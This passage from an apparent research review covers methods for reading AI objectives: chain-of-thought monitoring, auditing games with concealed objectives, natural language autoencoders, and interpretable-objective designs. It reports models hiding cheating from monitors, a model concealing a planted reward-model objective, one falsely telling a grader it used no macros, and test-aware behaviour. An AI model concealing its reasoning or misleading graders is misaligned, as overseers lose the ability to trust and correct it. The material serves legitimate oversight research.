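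The researchers then used the monitor in training to penalise the model for writing about cheating. The model cheated somewhat less and completed more tasks honestly, but the monitor missed almost all of the cheating that remained. The model could avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by not writing about it, and cheating could still earn the reward for the task. An overseer who relied on the written reasoning would have believed that the problem was nearly gone. The monitor in this experiment had access only to that reasoning, so one that also had access to the model's actions would presumably have caught more.

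OpenAI therefore recommends that developers avoid putting strong pressure on the chain of thought. Unfiltered reasoning may be unsuitable for users, so OpenAI suggests having a separate model summarise or clean it up for them while the monitor reads the original. For a similar reason, OpenAI's work on confessions kept the reward for honesty separate from the reward for the task.

### Measuring monitorability

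The March 2025 results came from one kind of task. By December, OpenAI had built 13 evaluations covering 24 environments, and its study that month sorts the evaluations into three types. In intervention evaluations, researchers change something in the model's situation, such as by adding a hint, and test whether a monitor can tell that the change influenced the answer. Process evaluations use problems with only a few possible solution methods and test whether the monitor can identify which one the model used. Outcome evaluations test whether the monitor can predict something measurable about the result, such as whether the model cheated.

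A monitor that flags everything will catch all misconduct, and one that flags nothing will never raise a false alarm, so the score has to take account of both kinds of error:

Score = share of true cases flagged × share of innocent cases cleared

A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, while one that catches 90% of the true cases and clears 80% of the innocent ones scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

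Most leading reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor, and in almost every setting, reading their reasoning worked better than watching only their actions and answers. Models that reasoned for longer were usually easier to monitor. But models were very hard to monitor in one test of sycophancy, the tendency to go along with what the user seems to want. This is discouraging because a wish to please the user is the kind of objective that reinforcement learning from human ratings might produce.

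OpenAI also examined whether reinforcement learning was making models' written reasoning less informative. In two of its large training runs, monitorability rose at first and then stayed roughly level. OpenAI acknowledges that two runs can't rule out a decline at larger scales.

Model size had a clearer effect. The researchers trained a family of models, using amounts of computing power for initial training that varied about a hundredfold, and compared them at equal levels of ability. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could often nearly match the ability of a larger one that reasoned briefly, while being easier to monitor. This fits the working-memory argument, since a larger model can do more between one written token and the next. Using the smaller model takes more computing power and sacrifices some ability, a tradeoff OpenAI calls the "monitorability tax". However, the researchers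 trained each model only once, and one didn't fit the trend.

Each of these evaluations measures whether a monitor can identify one fact about one piece of work. To learn about an objective, an overseer would have to compare what a model wrote across many tasks. If a coding assistant kept writing that it needed the tests to pass and rarely mentioned whether the software worked, that would be decent evidence about its learned objective, even if no single passage was suspicious.

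### Whether models can shape what they write

A model that could control its written reasoning could write something harmless while pursuing another objective. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) tested this ability on more than 13,000 tasks from established benchmarks, each with an added instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or to avoid certain keywords.

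The 13 models tested rarely followed the instruction, with success rates ranging from 0.1% to 15.4%. Models often noted in their reasoning that they were failing to comply, but kept failing. Larger models did somewhat better, but models did worse when they reasoned for longer. One small open model's success rate fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning. Telling the models they were being monitored raised success rates only slightly.

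OpenAI took this as a sign that models would also struggle to disguise their reasoning for purposes of their own. But following a formatting rule is only a proxy for that ability, and the researchers did not know why the models were so bad at it or whether that would change. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published that September, reports that the company's newest model is far better at controlling its reasoning text and that its monitorability has declined.

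The same document gives some support to the working-memory argument. OpenAI gave Astra mathematical problems to solve covertly during a programming task, choosing problems that it could not solve without written reasoning. A monitor looking for unrelated mathematics in Astra's reasoning and actions detected it every time. But Astra can do many more tasks without written reasoning than earlier models could, and the argument does not apply to those tasks.

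### The conditions for relying on it

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* calls the opportunity to monitor written reasoning fragile, since it will last only if models keep doing their long reasoning in words. When Fortune (2026) and other outlets reported that Astra passes its activations through some of the same layers repeatedly before producing a token, safety researchers worried that this condition was already failing. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's (quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*). Repeating layers adds hidden computation much as enlarging a model does, as Raschka points out, so the total depth probably matters more than how the designers achieved it. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, has proposed that companies regularly publish externally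 verified information about how much unwritten reasoning their designs allow.

Training would also have to leave the written reasoning unaffected, which is difficult. Even if developers never score the reasoning, training the model to give answers that people like can change it, because the same weights produce both. A penalty for long reasoning might teach a model to leave out important steps. Developers who use a monitor to find and fix flaws in their training tasks may, over several generations of models, select for cheating that the monitor doesn't notice. Very large amounts of reinforcement learning might also cause the text to drift away from ordinary English without anyone intending it.

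The signatories think a developer might reasonably train on a model's reasoning if doing so made the model much safer and only slightly harder to monitor. They recommend that companies measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to release a model. If monitorability fell during training, for example, a company might release an earlier version.

They also don't settle whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning. Some dangerous actions may need very little reasoning, particularly once people routinely trust AI systems with important work. A more capable model can also do more reasoning in its activations, without writing it down. When a task doesn't require written reasoning, a monitor may still catch some misconduct, but *Chain of Thought Monitorability* warns that harmless-looking text is not strong evidence that the model is safe.

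## The view that objectives should be read from a model's internals

A model can leave its objective out of its answers and written reasoning, but whatever steers its behaviour has to act through its activations, so interpretability researchers hope to read the objective there. An accurate reading would be more useful than the model's own account because it should work even if the model withholds its objective or lies about it. But activations are unlabelled, and any translation of them into words may be wrong.

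### The auditing game

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could uncover an objective that a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 had learned to hide. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how the model was trained. It was first trained on documents about an invented University of Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, including a liking for recipes that contain chocolate and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. It was then trained to act on 47 of these preferences while concealing that it was doing so. Its hidden objective was to do whatever it believed a reward model would score highly.

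Questioning rarely gets a model trained to conceal its objective to reveal it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a copy of such a model from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. A user asked it why an explanation of photosynthesis gave a probability both as a percentage and as odds of 1:28. Before concealment training, the model replied that this came from a bias in the reward models used to train it. Afterwards, it called the odds format "simply a way of expressing probabilities that I find helpful". An automated interrogator almost never got the final model to admit its secret, even when the interrogator had been given the secret or could write the opening words of the model's replies.

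*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the original model's hidden objective without knowing beforehand what it was. Anthropic later gave the same task to AI agents that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* reports that a single agent succeeded 13% of the time, often failing because it fixated on an early hypothesis. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and the training data search were both key to success.

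The interpretability tool was a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few patterns in a large dictionary. Researchers call these patterns features and label each one by looking at the texts in which it is most active. The agents could win with a sparse autoencoder trained on the documents that had planted the objective, but failed with one trained on a corpus that lacked them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore worry that the tool mainly served as a complicated search engine for incriminating documents, which might be very rare or nonexistent for a real model.

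Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues had some success without that advantage. Using a sparse autoencoder trained on the ordinary Llama model, they found a feature in their copy that was active when the model quoted a country's population, added needless decimal places or recommended a film. These behaviours have little in common except that the model had learned that reward models score them highly. But the feature was active mainly on technical text, including chemistry, in the ordinary Llama model, so an auditor who did not already know the answer might have ignored it.

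### Asking questions about activations

Labelling features is slow, and a label describes only one pattern at a time. Some researchers instead train a language model to answer questions in ordinary English about activations. LatentQA is one such method. Activation oracles are trained similarly to answer any question about the activations they receive.

To train an activation oracle, a decoder that answers questions about a model's activations, researchers need activations whose content they already know. In one example, a user asks an assistant to construct a paradox involving quantum mechanics. The researchers record activations from the conversation and pair them with a question, such as "How does the assistant engage the user?", and the correct answer, "It presents paradoxes about quantum mechanics." After training on many such examples, the decoder can answer questions about activations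 from conversations it has never seen. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that activation oracles have recovered secrets that fine-tuning had put into a model and that appeared nowhere in its conversations.

Decoders need labelled examples, which is a serious limitation when the question is about objectives. As with training for self-reports, developers can supply the right answer only for objectives they planted, and have to hope the decoder also works on others. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own activation oracles, rewording a question could shift scores by about ten percentage points. One oracle, asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, confidently invented a story about memorable brand names. A question can also suggest its own answer. If an auditor asks whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker, the decoder might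 say yes because this sounds plausible.

### Turning activations into English and back

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, published in May 2026, describe a model's activations in words, without needing questions or labelled activations. The method starts with three copies of a language model. One, the target, stays unchanged. The second, the verbaliser, receives a single activation from the target and writes a description of it. The third, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to recover the original activation. If it comes close, the description must have preserved much of the activation's information.

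The verbaliser receives the activation in the place where its prompt would normally have the numbers for a word, and usually writes four or five short passages. The reconstructor contains only the target's layers up to the one that produced the activation. It processes the description, then applies a learned adjustment to its own final activation to produce its guess. Let h be the original activation, z the description, R(z) the reconstruction and h̄ the average activation:

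- Reconstruction error: L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²
- Fraction of variance explained = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

The double bars stand for the distance between two lists of numbers. Suppose an activation had just three numbers, (2, 5, 1), and the average activation was (3, 3, 3). Guessing the average would give a squared error of 1 + 4 + 4 = 9. If the description let the reconstructor guess (2, 4, 2), the error would fall to 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, and the fraction explained would be 1 − 2/9, or about 0.78. Anthropic's autoencoders reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

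Training improves both models at once. The reconstructor learns by regression to predict each real activation from its description. Reinforcement learning trains the verbaliser, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions.

Nothing in the reconstruction error requires the description to be readable. The two models could develop a private code, and in some early runs the text became garbled while reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guard against this in two ways. Before the main training, they give both models a warm start using summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. This alone typically brings the fraction explained to between 0.3 and 0.4. During the main training, they also penalise the verbaliser for drifting from the way it wrote after the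 warm start. In simplified form:

Verbaliser's reward = −‖h − R(z)‖² − β × D

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the verbaliser's next-word probabilities have moved, and β sets the strength of the penalty. To check for a private code, the researchers paraphrased descriptions, reordered their passages or translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

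These descriptions can contain information that a model does not report when asked. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to judge a blog author's age, a book's period or an essay writer's native language. For almost all of the 32 ways of asking they tried, the model did better when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the original text. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, so the test would be less informative for a stronger model.

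### Checking a description by editing it

Because the method can convert a model's internal states into descriptions and back, researchers can edit a description and test whether the change affects the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. The model usually ended the second line with "rabbit". The description of its internal state at the line break, before it had written the second line, already mentioned a rabbit.

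The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They reconstructed an activation from each version and took the difference, Δ = R(edited) − R(original). They then added this difference to the model's real activation at the line break:

new h = h + α × ‖h‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength of the change. When α was large enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and its most common endings became "mouse" and "house". The edit worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". This may be because the plan was spread over several words or had its main effect at another layer.

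A second experiment is evidence against the explanation that adding a vector associated with mice simply makes a model more likely to write about mice. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its system prompt included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although descriptions of its activations did. When the researchers edited these descriptions to state that even numbers were penalised, and steered the model with the difference between the two versions, it gave odd numbers far more often. The edit did not contain the answer, so it seems to have changed something that influenced the choice. However, the original behaviour was fragile and did not appear when the researchers tried the prompt through Anthropic's public interface.

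The descriptions have also helped find the cause of a fault that nobody planted. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, descriptions mentioned Russian well before the prompt reached the word "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced that word with "champagne". Across five such conversations in five languages, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model would eventually use and rarely mentioned others. The researchers suspected faulty training examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language, and they found such examples when they looked.

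In another case, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro in a training task that forbade macros, and added a line to its script saying it had used none. Its visible output did not explain why. Descriptions of its activations portrayed the line as a way to mislead the grader. If the descriptions are accurate, they give the kind of reason an auditor would want from an explanation of objectives.

### Suspecting a test without saying so

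Developers often test a model by putting it in a staged situation where it could do harm. The results are less informative if the model recognises the test, because it might behave differently in real use. Monitors can look for this evaluation awareness in the model's written reasoning, but will miss it if the model doesn't write it down.

In one such test, Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer named Kyle was going to replace it and that he was having an affair, but it did not blackmail him. Its reasoning never mentioned a test, but a description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of evaluation awareness in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding, although the model never mentioned any suspicion in those runs. The figure was 26% for problems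 from SWE-bench Verified, a common coding benchmark, and less than 1% for real conversations.

To get these figures, the researchers took descriptions at 50 random points in each response and counted the response if any description indicated awareness of a test. They could not observe whether the model suspected a test, so they changed conditions that should make suspicion more or less likely. When they added or subtracted a vector associated with being tested, computed separately from the autoencoder, the measured rate rose or fell as expected. Rewriting prompts to look more like ordinary requests lowered the rate or left it unchanged in all eleven evaluations where they tried it.

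The absolute rates are harder to interpret. If each description had an independent chance p of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 50 would be:

1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰

If p is 0.1%, about 5% of responses would be flagged falsely, and if p is 1%, almost 40% would be. The low rate in real conversations suggests that false alarms are rare there, but they might be more common in text that resembles a benchmark. The method can also miss real cases. In the blackmail test, it found evaluation awareness less often than a search of the written reasoning did, partly because 50 points cover little of a response thousands of words long. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the rates only to compare evaluations or conditions.

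If an auditor asks a model afterwards whether the situation was a test, the question might prompt the model to notice clues that it had not put together while acting, and the model might not answer honestly. A verbaliser, which describes a model's activations in words, has less opportunity to work out something new because it receives only one activation.

### Returning to the hidden objective

Anthropic then used the new method on the model from the auditing game. The auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic chose because it did not know about the original game. To win, the agent had to establish that the model knew its odd behaviours exploited the biases of reward models. Without access to the training data, agents won between 12% and 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder, and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability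 tools.

In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read descriptions from across the reply, and found the behaviour labelled as one of the "known reward model biases". Sparse autoencoders revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes but not the objective behind it. The new tool helped agents connect behaviours, though not find many more of them. Shenoy and colleagues' adapter had failed to connect them in a similar model.

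Most attempts still failed, and success depended on choosing the right layer. Descriptions from layers just before the model's midpoint mentioned reward models, while those from two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but not the idea that linked them. An auditor who didn't know what to look for might choose the wrong layer. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals. They had reasons for the change, but it makes the result harder to compare with earlier ones.

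A more basic problem is that the verbaliser began as a copy of the model under investigation, so its own weights contained what that model had learned about the invented Oxford study. When a description mentioned reward-model bias, the information could have come from the activation or from the verbaliser's memory. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* acknowledges the same ambiguity in its own experiments. Either source might be enough for an auditor who only wants to know what objective a model has, but the verbaliser's memory can't show whether that objective was influencing a particular action. Using a copy of the model also makes the method somewhat closer to relying on the model's own testimony, although training rewards the copy for reconstruction and not for pleasing a questioner.

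Tools that read internals do not always beat simpler ones. On the AuditBench models, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues found that an agent with ordinary chat identified the hidden behaviour 35.5% of the time. The three best tools, which all used another model to write varied prompts for the target, raised this to more than half. Activation oracles and other internal tools helped on the models that were easiest to audit, but on average made agents do worse on models with stronger concealment training. These tests did not include natural language autoencoders. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that they recovered the secret word from most models trained to conceal one. They did not match the best existing methods for comparing models at detecting emergent misalignment, a broad tendency to misbehave that results from training on a narrow task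 and is closer to an objective than a secret word is.

### Invented details

The descriptions often contain false statements. At the line break in the rabbit couplet, for instance, one description quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked descriptions against the text the model had been processing and found that claims about themes were more reliable than claims about details. A description of a passage about Korean royal records might correctly identify the subject but name a source that the passage never mentioned.

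Claims were more likely to be true if they recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring words. Deleting a true claim also tended to harm reconstruction more than deleting a false one, though the difference was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly level throughout training. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for recurring themes in the descriptions and give less weight to any single statement.

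Rewarding accuracy directly can reduce errors. Bazzani and Mossing added a judge that rewarded claims it could confirm from the text and penalised those it could refute. Using the judge throughout training made the descriptions vague, so they used it only for a short final phase, and false claims became much less common. But both this judge and Anthropic's study of errors could check only claims about the text. An auditor cares most about claims such as "the model is trying to mislead its grader", which nobody can check by rereading the prompt.

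Alternatively, the verbaliser may mostly guess the nearby text and rewrite it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls this the usual objection to any method that reads activations in natural language. Anthropic's descriptions sometimes quote the prompt, but they have fewer than 500 tokens and training used longer passages, so the verbaliser could not copy everything.

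### Identifying a state without explaining it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object to using reconstruction to test whether a description of an activation is true. They argue that a good reconstruction shows only that the description contains enough information to pick out the activation, and that such a description can still be wrong about what the activation does.

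They imagine a description with two parts. The first identifies a state as one that is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately". The second explains it as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be all that the reconstructor needs. Somebody could then delete the second part, or replace it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, without making the reconstruction worse. If i is the identifying part, and c and c′ are a true and a false explanation, the two descriptions earn the same reconstruction reward whenever:

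‖h − R(i, c)‖ = ‖h − R(i, c′)‖

The false explanation would even earn a higher reward if its wording happened to move the reconstruction closer to h. Šekrst and Geld compare the problem to a police line-up, where a witness may describe a suspect well enough for the police to find him but be wrong about what he did that night.

They interpret Anthropic's deletion experiment this way. False claims related to the text helped reconstruction more than unrelated false claims did, as one would expect if the score rewards closeness to the right region rather than truth. They add that if training penalised false claims, such claims should have become rarer.

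Other experiments suggest that reconstruction is an imperfect guide. Bazzani and Mossing found that every auditing score improved early in training, but descriptions later became less informative about a book's period or the method behind a mathematical answer, even as reconstruction kept improving. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) reports that better reconstruction of activations does not always lead to better reconstruction of behaviour. A developer therefore can't make the explanations truer just by training for a higher reconstruction score, though neither result shows that the explanations are usually false.

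### What interventions and other evidence can settle

Anthropic's researchers use descriptions to suggest hypotheses, then look for independent evidence. They don't claim that reconstruction proves a description true. The faulty training examples supported the explanation of the Russian replies, and a separate method that traces influences inside the model supported their reading of a case where the model ignored a rigged calculator. The rabbit and reward edits are a further reply to Šekrst and Geld, since editing the words of an explanation changed what the model did.

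Šekrst and Geld accept that these edits show a causal connection. They argue that the evidence for it came from steering the model and watching its behaviour, and that the reconstruction score added nothing. They also doubt Anthropic's suggestion that the reward experiment revealed a belief. The model would have responded the same way if the state had been a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards certain outputs, as it might have been. This distinction matters less to an overseer if the description also predicts behaviour in new situations. A single edited prompt is weak evidence of that, but many varied ones could show whether the model consistently pursues what the description names.

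Evidence about ordinary behaviour is less encouraging. *Would this change your answer?* tested whether tools that read a model's activations help to predict which prompt edits will change its behaviour. In one example, Google's Gemma misread a short program, apparently because two inputs were named "max" and "min". Renaming them "a" and "b" reduced the number of answers with this error from 26 of 30 to 1. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and judged whether a proposed edit would change the model's behaviour. Giving the predictor an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder did not improve its accuracy.

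The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. When an edit changed the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions explicitly named the cause in only 0.6% of cases. The paper suggests that planted objectives are easier to find because they appear in activations as something out of place, such as reward models in a conversation about omelettes. The cause of a natural behaviour is often an ordinary part of the prompt. An objective that a model developed through normal training might look just as ordinary, and success in auditing games would then overstate how well these tools work on real models.

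The same paper questions how much the descriptions contributed to Anthropic's case studies. Its researchers described the language-switching fault to two older Claude models without giving the cause. One model included the right kind of faulty training data among its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and the other did so in six of ten. Reading activations may still help an auditor who is searching thousands of conversations and doesn't yet know which behaviour needs explaining.

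Šekrst and Geld's main practical worry is that auditors have the least independent evidence where they need it most. Researchers can check a description of an objective they planted because they know what the objective is, but they have no known objective to compare against for a model in normal use. Šekrst and Geld propose reporting the identifying and explanatory parts of a description separately, and marking the explanation as a hypothesis until somebody has tested it by changing the model's internal state. They would also publish the rate of false claims about the text, as a minimum estimate of how often claims about the model's processing are wrong. The evidence required should increase with the harm that a mistaken explanation could do.

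The tests need not take much computation. An auditor could edit the explanatory part of a description and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the reconstruction score is not evidence for that part. If it does, the auditor can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and compare its behaviour with what the explanation predicts. Producing the descriptions takes more computation, since each one is hundreds of words long. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a conversation longer than about ten thousand tokens, so auditors have to choose which tokens to describe.

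The evidence on evaluation awareness supports a narrower conclusion than the descriptions suggest. Anthropic's three checks show that something inside Opus 4.6 tracks the difference between tests and real use. Šekrst and Geld point out that it could be a response to artificial wording or benchmark formatting rather than a belief about being tested. Either would give a developer some reason to make tests more realistic. The developer would have to suppress that state and see whether the model then blackmailed Kyle before concluding that it had held back because it suspected a test.

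## The view that systems should be built with objectives people can read

Auditors have to search a model's activations for its objective because nobody wrote it down. Some researchers would rather build systems whose objectives are written down. SHRDLU and MYCIN worked this way, but only in domains small enough for programmers to describe by hand. Newer proposals keep the learning that makes today's systems capable, and aim either to keep the objective in a form people can inspect or to do without an objective.

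### An objective in its own module

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, presents the best-known design in a position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022). It has six modules. The perception module estimates the current state of the world, and a world model predicts how that state would change if the system took a given action. A cost module gives each state a number, which LeCun describes as "discomfort". The actor searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost. The remaining modules are a short-term memory and a configurator, which adapts the other modules to the task.

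In simplified form, where x is what the sensors receive, s a state, a an action and C the cost:

- s₀ = Enc(x)
- sₜ₊₁ = Pred(sₜ, aₜ)
- Choose a₀, a₁, … to minimise C(s₁) + C(s₂) + …

Suppose a kitchen robot scores each plan by adding the number of minutes it takes to 50 times the chance of breaking a glass, then picks the plan with the lowest score. A quick way of clearing the table takes 4 minutes and has a 20% chance of breaking a glass, so it scores 4 + 10 = 14. A careful way takes 9 minutes and has a 2% chance, so it scores 9 + 1 = 10. The robot chooses the careful way, and an engineer who wants to know why can look at the two sums, which are a faithful explanation because the robot used them to choose.

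Unlike a reinforcement-learning score, the cost in LeCun's design stays in the running system, which uses it whenever it plans. Changing the cost should therefore change the behaviour without retraining. LeCun's (2024) requirements include systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning".

But "glass" in the robot's cost function is only the engineer's label. The world model represents the kitchen as lists of numbers learned from data, and some component has to compute from those numbers whether a glass is broken. If that component actually detects shards on the floor, the robot can lower its cost by pushing the shards under a cupboard. The formula would look the same either way, so an engineer would have to interpret the learned numbers to find the problem, as interpretability researchers already try to do. The meaning of those numbers might also shift as the world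 model keeps learning.

Other parts of the design make the objective harder to read. The cost module includes a critic, which learns to estimate future costs, and it could learn the wrong thing, as the CoinRun agent's reward estimates did. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, the configurator sets up the cost for each task, so an overseer would need to know what the configurator had done. In slides from an April colloquium, LeCun (2022) also describes a faster mode in which the system reacts without planning, and the written cost might not explain those reactions well.

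Planning also creates subgoals that nobody wrote. The kitchen robot might lock the door because people walking through slow it down and knock its arm. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that self-preservation and control over one's surroundings are useful for achieving almost any goal. A system could therefore acquire them as subgoals even if its written objective were harmless.

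LeCun's answer is to add guardrail terms to the objective that penalise dangerous outcomes whatever the task. An explicit planner also chooses its actions before taking them, so a monitor could examine the plan and spot the locked door. Both replies are reasonable, but they depend on somebody being able to recognise danger in the predicted states, which the world model represents in its own numerical encoding.

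Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun considers large language models a dead end and has since left Meta to build world models at his start-up, AMI. A better world model would make such a planner more capable, but it would not determine which outcomes the planner should prefer or make its representations readable.

### A predictor without goals

LeCun's system would still be an agent, because it would act to bring about the outcomes it rates highly. Yoshua Bengio, who like LeCun has won the Turing Award, thinks agency is the source of the danger. His proposed Scientist AI would explain the world and estimate probabilities without preferring any outcome. If that worked, the system would have no objective of its own to disclose to its creators.

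The 2025 version has a world model that generates theories of cause and effect, stated in ordinary or formal language, and an inference machine that uses the theories to answer questions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a revised design. A Predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true, and an Explainer generates other statements relevant to the question. Ordinary code, which people can audit, releases or withholds the answer.

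Human writing is full of goals, mistakes and lies, and a model that learns to imitate it may pick these up. The designers would therefore rewrite the training data first. If somebody wrote that AI will never surpass humans, the dataset would record only that this person wrote it, and where and when. The claim itself would be a separate statement with its own probability of being true. The Predictor would then have to explain why the person wrote it, and the claim's truth is only one possible reason.

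The Predictor can answer a question directly or by averaging over the Explainer's hypotheses. If the hypotheses z exclude one another and cover every possibility, the answers should satisfy the law of total probability:

P(answer) = sum over z of P(z) × P(answer | z)

An overseer might ask whether a coding assistant will edit the test file the next time it meets a hard bug. Suppose the Predictor gives a 30% probability to the hypothesis that the assistant tends to make tests pass by the shortest route, and 70% to the hypothesis that it tends to produce working software. If an edit has a 60% chance under the first hypothesis and a 5% chance under the second, the overall probability of an edit is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 21.5%. The overseer gets this forecast and readable claims about the assistant's learned objective.

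*Latent Coherence* (2026) points out that a predictor that breaks this rule gives answers that depend on how someone splits up the question. Scientist AI's training would penalise such inconsistencies, a constraint that ordinary written reasoning doesn't have. Bengio and colleagues argue that this also discourages empty rationales, because a hypothesis that sounds relevant but doesn't support the conclusion would make the probabilities inconsistent.

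To avoid creating goals, the developers would train the Predictor on a fixed dataset and never reward it, or choose between versions of it, according to what happened after people used its answers. A chatbot rewarded for users' approval can learn to flatter them, but the Predictor would receive no comparable signal. Training might still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident, so Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on how likely that is:

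P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of Predictors that are dangerous at any given level of training error, before training has favoured some over others, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. To illustrate, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The proof does not establish that R and C are small, so most of the safety case rests on informal arguments that they are. According to these arguments, R should be small because serious harm would take many coordinated false reassurances, and C should be small because nothing in training rewards such reassurances. The result does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or the safety of agents built on top of the Predictor.

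Even if the theories were readable, the inference machine's quick answers would generally remain uninterpretable, as Bengio and colleagues accepted in 2025. They compared the machine to a physicist who knows the equations for flowing water but judges its movement by an intuition she can't put into words. A user could ask for more and more detailed explanations, but the machine might not have used that reasoning to reach its quick answer.

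An objective could hide in the network that does the inference, and it need not appear in any of the theories the system writes down. The 2025 paper argues that theories containing hidden agendas would be improbable, because the design favours short theories and each extra bit halves a theory's prior probability. Ten extra bits would make a theory 1,024 times less likely. That penalty applies only to the written theories. For the network, the paper argues instead that scheming would use up computing capacity needed for accurate predictions.

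The 2026 paper also replies that a hidden optimiser would either show up in the explanations or have to keep making coordinated errors on questions about safety, which the proof treats as rare. But the paper acknowledges that it only partly solves the problem of getting a model to report what it knows, and that the network could hold beliefs it can't express in words.

People could also turn the Predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve some goal and feeding back the results. The goal would be readable because a person typed it in, but the problem of unwritten subgoals would return.

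Scientist AI is still at an early stage. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that Bengio launched LawZero, the nonprofit developing it, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. The 2026 paper specifies what rewriting the training data must achieve but provides no finished algorithm for doing it. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA for training and evaluating core components at scale.

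Developers still train the most powerful models by imitation and reward. Scientist AI could monitor these models and block harmful actions, according to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). The 2025 plan was to begin by fine-tuning an existing model as the monitor. That would be quicker, but the monitor would start from a network trained in the way Bengio wants to avoid.

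### Showing an objective by example

People can know a machine's objective exactly and still not understand it. In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) gave a simulated self-driving car a reward function with five weights: −64 for closeness to another car, −0.1 for acceleration, −1 for changes from the initial speed, −0.1 for turning and −0.5 for distance from the goal. A passenger reading this list would still have little idea whether the car was about to brake. The researchers therefore had the car demonstrate its priorities in situations chosen to teach a person the most.

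To choose well, the car needs a model of how people learn from what they see. Let θ be a candidate set of weights and ξ₁ to ξₙ the drives a person has watched:

- P(θ | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) ∝ P(θ) × P(ξ₁ | θ) × … × P(ξₙ | θ)
- P(ξ | θ) ∝ e^(−λd)

The first line is the updating rule under which the CoinRun observer could not tell two objectives apart. The second is one of several models that Huang and colleagues tried, where d measures how far the drive is from the best drive under θ, and λ measures how sharply the person notices the difference. The car has access to its true weights, so it can search for the situations that most increase the probability a person assigns to those weights.

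A simpler car might have only two weights, one for closeness to other cars and one for delay, and choose the action with the lowest weighted total. A passenger thinks it equally likely that the car is defensive, with weights of 3 and 1, or aggressive, with weights of 1 and 3. If the next lane is empty, both kinds of car merge immediately and the passenger learns nothing. If another car is there, merging ahead of it scores 2 for closeness and 0 for delay, while merging behind scores 0 and 2. A defensive car would merge behind, because its total would be 2 rather than 6. An aggressive car would merge ahead for the same reason.

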